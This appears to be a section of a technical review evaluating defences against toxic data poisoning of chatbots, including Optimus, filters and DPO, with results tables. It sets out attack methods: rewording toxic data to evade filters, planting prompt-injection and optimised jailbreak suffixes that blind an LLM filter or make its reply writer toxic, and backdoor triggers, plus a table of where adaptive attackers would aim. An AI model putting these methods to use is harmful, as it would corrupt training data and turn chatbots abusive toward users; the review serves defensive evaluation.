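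- **π_ref** is a frozen copy of the chatbot as it was after fine-tuning.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- **β** is a positive constant that controls how far the chatbot may move from the frozen copy.

At the start, π and π_ref are the same, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0 and σ is 0.5. Training can raise J by making the replacement more probable than it was, or the toxic response less probable. If the replacement becomes ten times as probable and the toxic response a tenth as probable, then with β at 0.3 the value inside σ is 0.3 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 1.38, and σ is about 0.80. The size of each further adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so training changes the chatbot less on comparisons it already gets right.

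A smaller β makes 1 − σ shrink more slowly, which lets the chatbot drift further from the frozen copy. A toxic pair that the filter missed supplies no comparison. Optimus can correct what the chatbot learned from that pair only if training on the flagged pairs also improves its responses in similar conversations, as Cheruvu and colleagues expect with DPO.

The full process took about 4.1 hours for LLaMA-2-Chat on the specialised data, compared with 1.2 hours for fine-tuning alone on the same two graphics processors.

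### What each stage contributes

When Cheruvu and colleagues used only Optimus's filter and deleted the flagged pairs, LLaMA-2-Chat's RTR on toxic contexts fell from 50.8% to 28.2% on the offensive data and from 59.6% to 44.1% on the specialised data. On the specialised data, the filter would have removed five-sixths of the poison, yet the RTR fell by only about a quarter. The roughly 370 pairs it missed made up about 2% of the remaining data.

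With the full pipeline and canned replies, the RTR fell to 0.2% on the offensive data and 3.0% on the specialised data. With contextual replies, it fell to 1.2% and 3.2%. All four figures are well below the no-attack baselines of 8.8% and 13.1%.

Replacing Optimus's filter with a commercial one shows how well the later stages work when the filter is weaker. The table gives the RTR on the specialised data, with the value for canned replies before the slash and the value for contextual replies after it.

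| Filter | No defence | Deletion only | Healing data | Healing data and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59.6 | 53.0 | 14.4 / 19.5 | 6.8 / 9.7 |
| Perspective | 59.6 | 51.7 | 13.7 / 16.9 | 8.2 / 7.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the flagged responses instead of deleting the pairs. With Perspective and canned replies, this alone lowered the RTR from 51.7% to 13.7%, even though the filter missed the same toxic pairs in both runs. This is probably because the harmless pairs all come from friendly small talk, so after deletion, the remaining toxic pairs are almost the only examples of how to respond to a hostile or troubled message. Replacement keeps these messages in the data and gives most of them a harmless response, so the model trains on more good examples than bad ones.

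DPO removed a further 5 to 10 points, but it is not enough on its own. With Optimus's own filter and contextual replies, using DPO but no healing data in the fine-tuning step left an RTR of 30.87% on the specialised data, compared with 3.2% for the full pipeline.

The full pipeline didn't always reach its goal with a weaker filter. On the offensive data, OpenAI's filter with contextual replies gave an RTR of 15.4%, above the 8.8% baseline. Canned replies lowered it to 2.8%. Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that Optimus works even with biased or imperfect classifiers, but the result with contextual replies is an exception.

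The RTR also depends heavily on the DPO settings. In tests with Perspective, contextual replies and the specialised data, it ranged from 21.8% after one epoch at a low learning rate to 7.5% after three epochs at a rate ten times higher. In a related test, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the RTR from 10.9% to 7.5%. However, the main experiments list the same settings as the 10.9% run and report 7.7%. These results should match, but they differ by about 3 points, nearly as much as the effect of β. An evaluator should therefore fix the DPO settings before running the attack and repeat the DPO step several times. Stronger DPO training also affects the quality of the replies.

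### When the filter misses one kind of toxicity

Average recall can hide poor recall in one sub-category. Cheruvu and colleagues therefore lowered the recall of Optimus's filter to between 15% and 45% for one specialised sub-category at a time, leaving the other two unchanged. They then ran the full pipeline with contextual replies on LLaMA-2-Chat. Each figure in the table is the RTR over all toxic contexts, not just those in the weakened sub-category.

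| Recall for the weakened sub-category | Biased opinion | Toxicity agreement | Risk ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.6 | 46.0 | 9.8 |
| 25% | 13.9 | 37.6 | 8.3 |
| 35% | 12.9 | 28.7 | 9.6 |
| 45% | 10.4 | 28.3 | 8.2 |

From this they conclude that Optimus can tolerate extreme bias, up to an 85% loss of recall for a single sub-category. That is roughly true for biased opinion, where the RTR stayed close to the 13.1% baseline, and for risk ignorance, where it stayed below the baseline, but not for toxicity agreement, where it was more than twice the baseline even at 45% recall and three and a half times the baseline at 15%. Cheruvu and colleagues point out that this is still lower than the roughly 60% without Optimus, but their stated goal was the baseline rate.

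The results for the other two sub-categories are also less reassuring than they look. Weakening the filter for risk ignorance raised the overall RTR from 3.2%, its value at normal recall, to 9.8%. An overall rate can also hide a failure in a small sub-category. Separate rates that Cheruvu and colleagues give in another test imply that about 44% of the test contexts concern toxicity agreement, 29% biased opinion and 27% risk ignorance. An overall RTR of 9.8% could therefore mean toxic replies to more than a third of the risk ignorance contexts and to none of the others.

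Results with the commercial filters suggest that something like this does happen. For example, with Perspective as the filter and contextual replies, the full pipeline had an overall RTR of 7.7%, well below the baseline. But the rate was 18.98% for risk ignorance, compared with 4.18% for biased opinion and 2.96% for toxicity agreement. A chatbot that misses signs of distress in nearly one in five conversations would therefore pass a test based only on the overall rate.

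An attacker can choose which kind of toxicity to plant, so the filter's weakest sub-category matters more than its average. An attacker who knew that the filter was weak on toxicity agreement would plant only that kind. The evaluator should repeat the recall test and report the RTR separately for each sub-category.

### Other ways to decide which examples to trust

Optimus relies on a model to assess whether each example is safe. So do some other recent defences, such as StarDSS, which scores a reply piece by piece. But a developer can also defend a model without using a text classifier.

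The Bayesian Data Scheduler, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, introduced, judges examples by how well they fit with a trusted dataset. The developer supplies a set of harmful requests paired with safe answers, and the model trains on this set and on the untrusted data at the same time. Each untrusted example i has an adjustable score wᵢ, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights sᵢ that add up to 1. At each step, leaving out random noise and a term for prior assumptions, the score changes in proportion to

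−sᵢ (ℓᵢ − Σₖ sₖ ℓₖ)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i, a measure of how badly the model predicts the response. The sum is the weighted average loss over the untrusted examples. An example's weight rises if its loss is below this average and falls if its loss is above it. Because the model is also learning safe answers, it tends to predict harmful responses badly, so their weights shrink.

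Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 untrusted examples, 10% of them harmful. The model gave unsafe replies to 33.7% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 1.2% with the scheduler. Even when every untrusted example was harmful, the rate with the scheduler was only 1.8%. The scheduler had no benign untrusted examples to favour in that case, so the trusted dataset must contribute a good deal.

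The trusted dataset is also the main limitation. In these experiments, the safe answers and the planted harmful ones came from closely related collections, so the trusted examples suited the attack unusually well. A developer who doesn't know what kind of toxicity to expect may not have such a good match. An adaptive attacker would look for toxic replies with a low loss, such as a short "yes" that agrees with a hateful message, since a common word may be easy to predict even when it is the wrong reply. Hu and colleagues also tried attacks with unfamiliar kinds of data and attacks meant to change the model's identity, and the rate of unsafe replies stayed at around 1%, but neither kind of attack involved choosing examples for their low loss.

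In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) rewrite a small part of the training data, 5% by default, to include cautious and responsible language. GPT-4o produces several versions of each text using a list of more than 500 safety-related words and phrases. The method discards any version that is over 10% less helpful than the original, then keeps the three that the model predicts least well in training, on the theory that it learns more from such texts. This process repeats for five rounds. The method doesn't try to find the harmful examples, and in the default setting they stay in the data unchanged.

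A developer can use the rewritten texts before, during or after the fine-tuning that contains the attack. When 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, an undefended Llama-3-8B gave safe answers to 15.2% of harmful requests. This rose to 44.6% with the texts used before fine-tuning, 83.6% during, 91.7% after, and 99.2% at all three stages. Liu and colleagues explain that the most recent training has the most influence on a model. This helps a developer repair a model after an attack, but it also leaves a chatbot that learns from its users exposed, because the next batch of conversations will always come after the latest repair.

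Both methods were designed for models that might help with dangerous requests, and their results measure whether the models help with them. These results aren't comparable with an RTR, and they don't show that either method would stop a chatbot from insulting people or agreeing with a bigot.

### Where an adaptive attacker would aim

The table lists the parts of each defence that depend on the attacker's text and what an attacker would try to achieve there. The entries for the last two defences are inferences from how they work.

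| Defence | Part that can be attacked | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Training-time filter | Toxicity classifier | Toxic pairs that pass as harmless and stay in the data |
| Multi-level filter | Classifier on the training data | The same |
| | Classifier on the chatbot's replies | A chatbot whose own toxic replies also pass as harmless |
| ATCON | Classifier that assigns the markers | Toxic pairs that carry the clean marker |
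| Optimus | Safety-trained model that answers yes or no | A "yes" for toxic pairs, through rewording or jailbreak text |
| | Model that writes contextual replies | A toxic replacement, which fine-tuning and DPO then both reinforce |
| | DPO comparisons | Many missed pairs of one kind, so that no comparison covers them |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Loss on each example | Toxic replies that the model finds easy to predict |
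| | Trusted dataset | A kind of toxicity that its safe answers don't cover |
| Data to Defense | Balance of harmful and rewritten text | Enough harmful examples to outweigh the rewritten ones |
| | Order of training | Harmful examples in a later round, after the repair |

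## Rewording toxic training data so that the filter misses it

An attacker who rewords toxic examples has to find out which changes will fool the filter. The developer normally runs the filter in private, so the attacker practises on a stand-in called a surrogate classifier. A program makes a small change to a toxic message, checks that the meaning is roughly the same, and runs the surrogate on the result. It repeats this until the surrogate labels the message harmless or it runs out of changes to try. The attacker then plants the reworded message in the training data and hopes that the attack will transfer, meaning that the developer's filter will misclassify it too.

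### What the attacker knows about the filter

In a white-box test, the attacker has the defender's exact classifier and any instructions it runs on, so they can test rewordings on it directly and don't need them to transfer from another classifier. In a grey-box test, the attacker knows only part of this, such as the instructions but not which model reads them. In a pure transfer test, the attacker knows neither the classifier nor its instructions and relies entirely on the surrogate.

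White-box tests are the hardest for the defender. Transfer tests are often more realistic, but they can make a defence look stronger than it is, since the attack may fail only because the surrogate was poorly chosen.

An evaluator can measure the attack's effect on the filter directly, as the change in recall:

ΔR = (recall on the reworded toxic pairs) − (recall on the same pairs before rewording)

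Suppose an attacker rewords 1,000 toxic pairs, and the filter normally catches 90% of such pairs. The surrogate passes 800 of the reworded pairs, and half of those also get past the defender's filter. Of the other 200, the filter misses its usual 10%. In total 420 pairs survive, so recall is 58% and ΔR is −32 points. The transfer rate is 50%, but it includes any pairs the filter would have missed without the rewording. The change in recall accounts for these because it is measured against the filter's normal recall.

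### Rewording against the older defences

Weeks and colleagues ran a pure transfer test. Their surrogate was Unitary's public toxicity classifier, which detected 76% of the toxic comments in a Wikipedia test set. They reworded the messages with TextFooler, an existing tool that replaces words with synonyms until the classifier's label changes. When TextFooler failed, they planted the version that the surrogate scored as least toxic.

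The table shows the RTR at a 30% injection rate, first for the plain attack and then for the reworded one. The messages came from TBot, except in the backdoor attack on BlenderBot, which used TBot-S.

| Defence | DD-BART, toxic contexts | DD-BART, trigger | BlenderBot, toxic contexts | BlenderBot, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52 → 56.80 | 89.62 → 61.56 | 40.06 → 33.78 | 99.50 → 96.86 |
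| Training-time filter, own classifier | 5.86 → 36.72 | 0.02 → 46.56 | 2.22 → 15.84 | 0.02 → 2.78 |
| Training-time filter, Perspective | 10.86 → 31.00 | 0.72 → 38.70 | 10.80 → 13.14 | 0.04 → 2.40 |
| Multi-level filter | 5.42 → 18.24 | 0 → 13.38 | 1.02 → 13.68 | 0 → 0.16 |
| ATCON | 6.62 → 33.52 | 0 → 47.46 | 2.06 → 16.44 | 0.04 → 3.34 |

For DD-BART, rewording the toxic training data undid most of the protection from the training-time filter and ATCON. With the training-time filter, the RTR on clean contexts rose from 0 to 8.00%, so polite users were affected too.

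Rewording also weakens the attack. Without any defence, the DD-BART backdoor worked on 89.62% of trigger contexts with plain messages but only 61.56% with reworded ones. The synonyms may have made the abuse harder to learn, or some messages may have stopped being toxic. A message that passes the filter because it has become harmless isn't a successful evasion, so an evaluator should have people read a sample of the reworded text. Running the attack without a defence is also a useful check, because a reworded attack that no longer poisons an undefended chatbot can't show whether a defence works.

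Weeks and colleagues retrained their evaluation classifier on reworded samples before scoring the reworded attacks. This was sensible, because the old classifier might have missed abuse written to evade it, but it means that small differences between the results for plain and reworded attacks mean little. The retraining can't plausibly explain a rise from 0.02% to 46.56%.

The multi-level filter, which also checks the chatbot's replies, worked best against this attack. On DD-BART, adding the check on replies halved the RTR on toxic contexts, from 36.72% to 18.24%, whereas it had made almost no difference against the plain attack. Many of the toxic replies were therefore still easy to recognise, but the filter missed others, probably because the chatbot had learned the evasive wording from its training data.

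A backdoor can work even if few poisoned pairs get past the filter. An undefended backdoor attack on DD-BART that injected about 1,200 toxic pairs (a 5% injection rate) succeeded on 48.80% of trigger contexts. The reworded attack injected about 7,200 pairs and succeeded on 46.56% after filtering. If reworded pairs are as effective as plain ones, the filter may have caught five out of every six. Reworded pairs are probably less effective, in which case more of them must have got through.

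### Why the BlenderBot backdoor stayed weak

The reworded backdoor attack on BlenderBot reached 96.86% without a defence but only 2.78% with the training-time filter in place. Weeks and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the reworded samples transferred to the defender's classifier. The low result therefore came from the attacker's poor choice of surrogate and had little to do with BlenderBot itself. A better surrogate or rewording tool might have produced a much stronger attack.

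Poor transfer probably isn't the full explanation. If 16.5% of about 7,200 toxic pairs survived, nearly 1,200 remained, again as many as an attacker plants at a 5% rate when there is no defense. At that rate, the plain backdoor worked on 28.40% of BlenderBot's trigger contexts, ten times as many as the backdoor did after filtering.

The source of the messages may also have affected the results. TBot-S is effective largely because its messages are repetitive, and rewording followed by filtering may leave too few similar messages for the chatbot to learn from. Weeks and colleagues also used TBot-S against DD-BART, where the reworded backdoor reached 96.38% without a defence and 20.28% with the training-time filter. With TBot's more varied messages, the rate was lower without a defence, at 61.56%, but higher with the filter, at 46.56%. An evaluator who rewords only the attack that works best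 on an undefended chatbot may therefore miss the one that does the most damage when the filter is in place.

### Toxicity of a kind the filter never learned

An attacker may be able to evade a filter by choosing a kind of abuse that the filter's training data didn't cover, without rewording anything. To test this, Weeks and colleagues trained a second filter only on the "insult" category of the Wikipedia comments and ran it on the same planted messages. Its recall was 70.05% on the DD-BART data, compared with 96.67% for the filter trained on all the categories. On the BlenderBot data, its recall was 59.76%, compared with 95.76%.

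They didn't fine-tune a chatbot on what this narrower filter let through, so the effect on the RTR is unknown, but it would probably be large. If the indiscriminate attack on DD-BART planted 18,000 toxic pairs, the narrower filter would miss about 5,400 instead of 600. That is close to the 6,000 pairs that an attack with no defense planted at a 10% injection rate, which gave an RTR of 37.80% on toxic contexts.

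The experiment changed the defender's training data instead of the attacker's language, and few developers would train a filter on insults alone. Still, it shows that an attacker can benefit greatly from a gap in the filter's training, even without a surrogate. Optimus's filter avoids this particular problem because it uses no labelled examples of toxicity.

### Testing Optimus with PromptAttack

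Optimus uses a large language model as its filter, and there is some evidence that tools made for older classifiers, such as TextFooler, have little effect on such models. Cheruvu and colleagues therefore used PromptAttack, a newer method from *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023), designed to make a language model write examples that will mislead it.

PromptAttack gives the model a text and its correct label, then prompts it to make one of nine kinds of edit that would keep the meaning but change the label the model assigns. The edits range from typos and added characters to synonyms and full paraphrases. A fidelity check then discards versions that change too many words or drift too far from the original meaning. Among the remaining versions that the model mislabels, PromptAttack picks the one closest in meaning to the original. If there are none, it returns the original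 text.

Xu and colleagues measured success as the share of examples the model classified correctly before the attack but got wrong after it. On ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, the average success rate was 50.82% for Llama 2 7B and 63.20% for Llama 2 13B. Examples written with the 7B model also succeeded against GPT-3.5 38.15% of the time. The transfer figures for the 13B model are suspect because they match its direct attack figures to two decimal places on all six tasks.

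Cheruvu and colleagues describe their test as grey-box. The attacker knew the instructions for Optimus's filter, but didn't know which model it used and couldn't query it. LLaMA-2-Chat 13B reworded the toxic responses, and the 7B version served as the surrogate. The results below are for toxic contexts, with the LLaMA-2-Chat chatbot as the victim.

| | Offensive data | Specialised data |
|---|---|---|
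| RTR, plain attack, no defence | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| RTR, reworded attack, no defence | 47.7 | 59.8 |
| RTR, reworded attack, Optimus with canned replies | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| RTR, reworded attack, Optimus with contextual replies | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Change in the filter's recall, in points | −2.86 | −1.55 |

The RTRs of 0.2% and 1.8% are weaker evidence that Optimus withstands adversarial rewording than they appear, because the attack hardly changed the filter's recall. On the offensive data, recall fell by 2.86 points, so the filter missed about 340 more of the 12,000 toxic pairs. On the specialised data, it missed about 34 more out of 2,200. Rewording the filter's own instructions affects its recall on the offensive data more than the attack did. The task for the later stages of Optimus was therefore almost the same as in the plain attack, and the RTRs with contextual replies were also close to the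 plain attack's 1.2% and 3.2%.

Cheruvu and colleagues acknowledge that PromptAttack "did not produce highly effective adversarial samples". If the filter had its usual recall beforehand, the attack turned a net total of only about 3% of correctly flagged offensive pairs and 2% of specialised ones into misses, compared with half or more in the original PromptAttack tests. Part of the gap arises because the original averages include prompts with worked examples, which made the attack much more successful against Llama 2 7B. On one task, it succeeded 93.64% of the time with such a prompt and 50.58% with plain instructions. Optimus's prompts are closer to the plain instructions, but even 50% is far above 3%.

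On the specialised data, Optimus's filter was the 7B version of LLaMA-2-Chat, the same model that the attacker used as a surrogate. A reworded pair that fooled the surrogate should usually have fooled the filter too, so poor transfer doesn't explain the failure. PromptAttack must have found very few rewordings that fooled the surrogate.

Three features of the test may account for this:

- The attack changed only the response, while the filter also reads the context. In toxicity agreement, much of the evidence is in the context, which someone who publishes a poisoned dataset could reword too.
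- The edits had to be small. Character and word edits could change at most 15% of the words, and every version had to score at least 0.92 for similarity in meaning. An insult may not survive as an insult under those limits without staying recognisable.
- The model that wrote the new versions was itself safety-trained, so it may have refused to reword abuse or toned it down. Whenever no version met the conditions, the original response went into the dataset.

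Cheruvu and colleagues don't report how many responses stayed unchanged, a number that would help tell these explanations apart. An attacker could avoid the last problem by using a model without safety training.

### Reporting the attack's effect on its target

An evaluator should report an attack's effect on its target alongside the final RTR. A rewording attack targets the filter, so the evaluator should give the filter's recall on the planted pairs before and after rewording, and the share of pairs that the tool changed.

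Measuring how far the attack lowers the filter's recall is especially important when the final RTR is low. A high RTR after a defence is enough to show that the attack succeeded, so the results against the older filters are informative even though Weeks and colleagues published only one transfer rate. A low RTR can mean that the filter resisted a serious attack, that later stages made up for the filter's failure, or that the attack barely worked on anything. A large fall in recall would suggest the second explanation. A tiny fall could mean either that the filter is robust or that the attack was weak, and only tests with stronger attacks can settle which.

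In the PromptAttack test, the filter resisted one published method, but the test gives almost no information about how Optimus performs once rewording has defeated its filter. The runs with artificially lowered recall suggest that a rewording attack could do serious damage if it made the filter miss most of the toxicity agreement pairs.

### Optimus against reworded attacks in dialog-based learning

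Cheruvu and colleagues also tested Optimus against the reworded attacks that had defeated the older filters. They obtained the original code and data, poisoned DD-BART in the same way, and applied the full pipeline with contextual replies. The RTRs are averages over five trials.

| | Backdoor, clean | Backdoor, trigger | Indiscriminate, clean | Indiscriminate, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, original | 1.70 | 61.56 | 18.74 | 56.80 |
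| No defence, rerun | 1.16 | 62.18 | 13.76 | 54.78 |
| Multi-level filter, original | 0.10 | 13.38 | 1.70 | 18.24 |
| Multi-level filter, rerun | 0.16 | 15.56 | 1.7 | 18.08 |
| Optimus | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

The claim that Optimus brings the RTR "close to 0 in most cases" comes from these results. Optimus lowered the rate from 62.18% to 0.04% on trigger contexts and from 54.78% to 0.64% on toxic ones. With the multi-level filter, the rates were 15.56% and 18.08%. A test set of 1,000 contexts may not precisely measure rates as small as those with Optimus.

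The rerun baselines match the original ones to within about 2 points, except for the 5-point gap for the undefended indiscriminate attack on clean contexts. Chance probably doesn't explain this gap, because the plain version of the attack had a standard deviation of only 1.18 points across five trials. The software, data or scoring may have differed slightly. The gap does not affect the main result, since Optimus reduced the rate to 0.02% and the attack was clearly strong enough to poison an undefended chatbot.

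The more serious limitation is that the attacker hadn't adapted to Optimus. The synonyms in these messages had fooled Unitary's classifier, and the attacker hoped they would also fool another conventional classifier, such as the one in the multi-level filter. Optimus's filter is a very different kind of model, and synonyms may be a particularly poor way to mislead it. When Xu and colleagues tested each of their nine kinds of edit separately on GPT-3.5, replacing up to two words with synonyms was the least effective, with a success rate of 3.23%. The comparison therefore favours Optimus, because the attack was designed to evade filters like the multi-level one.

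Cheruvu and colleagues don't report the recall of Optimus's filter on the reworded conversations. The filter may have caught nearly all of them, or it may have missed many, with the replacement responses and DPO then counteracting the ones it missed. The second possibility would be much stronger evidence of robustness, but the published RTRs are consistent with both.

DD-BART was also comparatively easy to protect. In the earlier tests with plain, ready-made pairs, Optimus's filter and replacement responses cut the RTR of the underlying BART model to 0% on both datasets, even without DPO. With the same two stages, LLaMA-2-Chat still had an RTR of 0.9% to 7.6%. The near-zero rates in dialog-based learning may therefore not carry over to larger models, and Cheruvu and colleagues didn't run this test on one.

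## Planting jailbreak text in the training data

A developer who uses a language model to check training data has to put that data into the model's prompt. The model then receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's conversation as a single run of tokens, and it may follow a sentence in the conversation that is worded as an instruction. Researchers usually call this prompt injection. An attacker who uses it doesn't need to disguise abusive text, because the added instruction changes how the model handles that text.

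Language models already help prepare training data in ordinary pipelines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which models clean up text from sources such as web crawls, rewrite it into new formats and judge the results. The pipeline then accepts each result, discards it or sends it back for another attempt. Its purpose is quality rather than toxicity, but instructions planted on a web page could still reach the models.

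Jailbreak text in training data targets a model that the developer runs before training and that users never interact with, whereas a typed jailbreak prompt targets the finished chatbot. If the attack succeeds, a toxic example stays in the data, but it harms nobody until the chatbot has learned from it. The tests of Optimus can obscure this difference because they use versions of LLaMA-2-Chat as the filter, the writer of contextual replies and the chatbot itself. The attacks below target the filter and the writer.

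### Three attacks on Optimus

Cheruvu and colleagues ran three white-box jailbreak tests, all on the specialised data with contextual replies. The table includes the plain attack for comparison. The no-attack baseline is 13.1%.

| Text added to the poisoned pairs | Target | Effect on the target | RTR, no defence | RTR, Optimus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 59.6 | 3.2 |
| Hand-written instruction | Filter | Recall rose by 3.21% | 58.3 | 4.5 |
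| One optimised suffix | Filter | Recall fell by 52.23% | 47.3 | 7.9 |
| A generated suffix for each context | Model that writes replies | Toxic replies to 10.54% of contexts | 50.06 | 17.3 |

Cheruvu and colleagues don't say whether the changes in recall are percentage points or shares of the original recall. This hardly matters for small changes, but the filter's normal recall on this data is 83.21%, so a fall of 52.23% leaves about 31% if the figure is in percentage points and about 40% if it is a share of the original.

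### The hand-written instruction and the order of the prompt

The hand-written text, which came from earlier research on prompt injection, tells the model to drop its task and give the answer that marks the pair as harmless. It backfired slightly against Optimus, which caught 60 or 70 more of the 2,200 toxic pairs than usual. Perhaps a safety-trained model treats an attempt to override its instructions as another sign that the pair is toxic.

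Cheruvu and colleagues attribute this crude attack's lack of effect to the order of the filter's prompt. Optimus puts the conversation first and the yes-or-no instruction after it. Without this arrangement, known as sandwich prevention, recall would have fallen by 37.88%. They give no RTR for the version without it, so it is unclear whether the later stages would have made up for the lower recall.

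*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on language models that grade text. It also found that robustness depended heavily on the prompt template, even though all the templates were clear and well structured. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, puts the effect of the template at up to 40 percentage points, citing what appears to be the same benchmark. A robustness result for an LLM filter therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a developer who later tidies up the prompt needs to rerun the attack.

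In this nominally white-box test, the attacker had access to the filter's instructions, including their order, but planted a stock text written for other systems. An attacker using that knowledge would adapt the text to a prompt that ends with the developer's question. The RTR of 4.5% is good evidence that the filter resists copied jailbreaks, but little evidence that it resists tailored ones.

### The optimised suffix

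The optimised attack did use the attacker's access. A program repeatedly changes the tokens of a string and keeps the changes that make the filter more likely to answer "yes", which means the conversation is safe to continue. Cheruvu and colleagues ran this for 1,000 rounds on five toxic pairs to produce a single 150-token suffix meant to work on any toxic pair.

With the suffix in place, the filter would have missed between 1,300 and 1,500 of the 2,200 toxic pairs, compared with about 370 normally. The RTR with Optimus was still only 7.9%, well under the baseline, though a little above the 6.4% that the same model reached when Optimus ran on clean data. This result is much better evidence that the later stages work than the PromptAttack test, in which the filter lost hardly any recall.

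The result is surprisingly good compared with the recall stress test, where lowering recall to 45% for toxicity agreement alone left an RTR of 28.3%. Here recall was below 45% over the whole poisoned set, yet the RTR was far lower. One likely reason is that the suffix spread the misses over all three kinds of toxicity. The filter would then still have caught several hundred pairs, with examples of each kind, and the replacements and comparisons made from them could correct the chatbot's behaviour on similar contexts. This is a guess, because Cheruvu and colleagues don't break recall down by sub-category.

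The suffix also weakened the poison. Without any defence, the RTR fell from 59.6% to 47.3%, probably because the chatbot was trained on examples with a long string of odd tokens attached but tested on contexts without one. Some of the drop could come from the evaluation classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that LLM judges with high validation scores on ordinary harmful text can become unreliable on the distorted text that attacks produce. The classifier here was a smaller supervised model, but it may have the same weakness if the chatbot reproduces parts of the suffix in its replies.

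The RTR of 7.9% doesn't rule out a backdoor. If the suffix was part of the context, more than a thousand surviving examples paired the same unusual string with a toxic reply, which is how an attacker plants one. The chatbot could then behave well on ordinary test contexts and turn abusive whenever the string appears. An evaluator should measure the RTR both with and without the jailbreak text in the test contexts. Cheruvu and colleagues don't report the RTR with the text inserted.

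A developer can easily catch this particular attack, because any search for repeated text will find 2,200 copies of the same 150 tokens. An attacker could respond by optimising many different suffixes, but that would take more compute.

### Making the replacement replies toxic

The remaining attack targets the model that generates the contextual replies. That model takes only the context as input, so the attacker puts the jailbreak text there.

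Optimising a suffix takes much more computation here than it does for fooling the filter, because a toxic reply has to suit its context, rather than being the same word every time. Cheruvu and colleagues therefore used AmpleGCG-Plus, a language model trained to write jailbreak suffixes. For each context, they added an instruction to respond harmfully, generated ten suffixes of 20 to 50 tokens, and kept the one whose reply the attacker's copy of the classifier rated most toxic.

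The best of ten suffixes worked on only 10.54% of contexts, but the RTR with Optimus still rose to 17.3%. That is about a third higher than the 13.1% baseline, so Optimus missed its target, although Cheruvu and colleagues describe the result as close to the no-attack setting. The rate is also more than two and a half times the 6.4% for Optimus on clean data.

A small number of toxic replacements produced this result, about 190 if the filter flagged its usual share of the toxic pairs and at most about 230. The optimised suffix let through at least five times as many toxic pairs but did less than half the damage. The comparison is imperfect because the added text may also have changed the filter's recall, which Cheruvu and colleagues don't report for this test. But a large fall in recall had raised the RTR only to 7.9%, so missed pairs alone are unlikely to explain an RTR of 17.3%.

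The RTR of 17.3% isn't necessarily the worst case. AmpleGCG-Plus is a general tool, and an attacker who optimised suffixes against this particular writer might succeed on far more than a tenth of the contexts.

### Why preference optimisation survives a damaged filter but not toxic replacements

When the filter misses a toxic pair, DPO has one comparison fewer, but the others still teach the chatbot to prefer non-toxic replies. If a replacement is itself toxic, DPO teaches the chatbot to prefer one toxic reply to another. The harm starts before DPO, because the earlier fine-tuning step trains on the same replacement as if it were a good answer.

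Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that makes the difference more precise. If DPO training reaches its optimum, the chatbot's distribution over replies y to a context x is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

Here π_ref and β are defined as in the earlier DPO objective, π_w is the distribution of preferred replies, and π_l is the distribution of rejected replies. DPO therefore favours whatever is more common in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones.

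If the filter misses half of the toxic pairs at random, both distributions keep their shape and the ratio doesn't change, so DPO has the same optimum but fewer examples to learn from. If all the misses are of one kind, that kind disappears from the rejected replies and DPO gets no training signal to suppress it. This fits the poor results for toxicity agreement in the stress test.

Suppose that 90% of the preferred replies to some context are polite and 10% are toxic replacements from the jailbroken writer. Among the rejected replies, 80% are the attacker's planted abuse, 19% are polite replies that the filter flagged by mistake, and 1% resemble the writer's toxic output. The ratio of preferred share to rejected share is 0 for the planted abuse, 0.90/0.19 or about 4.7 for polite replies, and 0.10/0.01 or 10 for the writer's toxic replies. With β at 0.3, the exponent 1/β is 3.33, so DPO removes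 the planted abuse but multiplies the odds of the writer's toxic replies relative to polite ones by about 12.

The example depends on the writer's toxic replies being unlike the planted ones. If the two were similar, replies of that kind would also be common among the rejected replies, and DPO would suppress both. The formula also assumes that preferred and rejected replies are independent and that training reaches its optimum. Optimus has one comparison per context and trains for a few epochs, so the real shift would be much smaller.

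Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts that each had five replies of graded quality. When the rejected reply was always the worst, improving the preferred reply from low quality to the best raised the score on a conversation benchmark from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred reply was always the best, changing the quality of the rejected reply moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. They measured general quality and planted no toxicity, so the effect may not be the same size for planted toxic text.

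The rejected replies had little influence, which also helps explain the 7.9%. Only the toxic pairs had the suffix, so the filter would still have flagged about 560 harmless pairs by mistake. With so few toxic pairs caught, around two-fifths of the DPO comparisons would have used a harmless original response as the rejected reply, and Optimus still worked.

Protecting the preferred replies should therefore be the priority. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes discarding comparisons during training if their preferred reply is low-quality. A developer using Optimus could likewise run a toxicity classifier over the replacements. The developer should probably give the classifier each reply without its context, because the context contains the jailbreak text, but the classifier would then miss replies that are toxic only in context, such as "yes" to a toxic question. Canned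 replies avoid the problem because no model writes them, so the attacker has nothing to jailbreak. They worked about as well as contextual replies against the plain attack, though they ignore what the user said.

### Other evidence on models that screen or rewrite data

The attacks on Optimus's filter were probably not the strongest available. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, optimised injections against language models that grade text have succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time. Short phrases developed on small models also raised the scores given by larger ones, so an attacker may not need white-box access. However, in one set of experiments the survey covers, attackers who could only write the text under evaluation did 15 percentage points worse on average than those who could change the system prompt. Someone who plants training data has only the weaker kind of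 access. Grading an answer is a different task from flagging toxicity, so none of these rates predicts how Optimus would perform.

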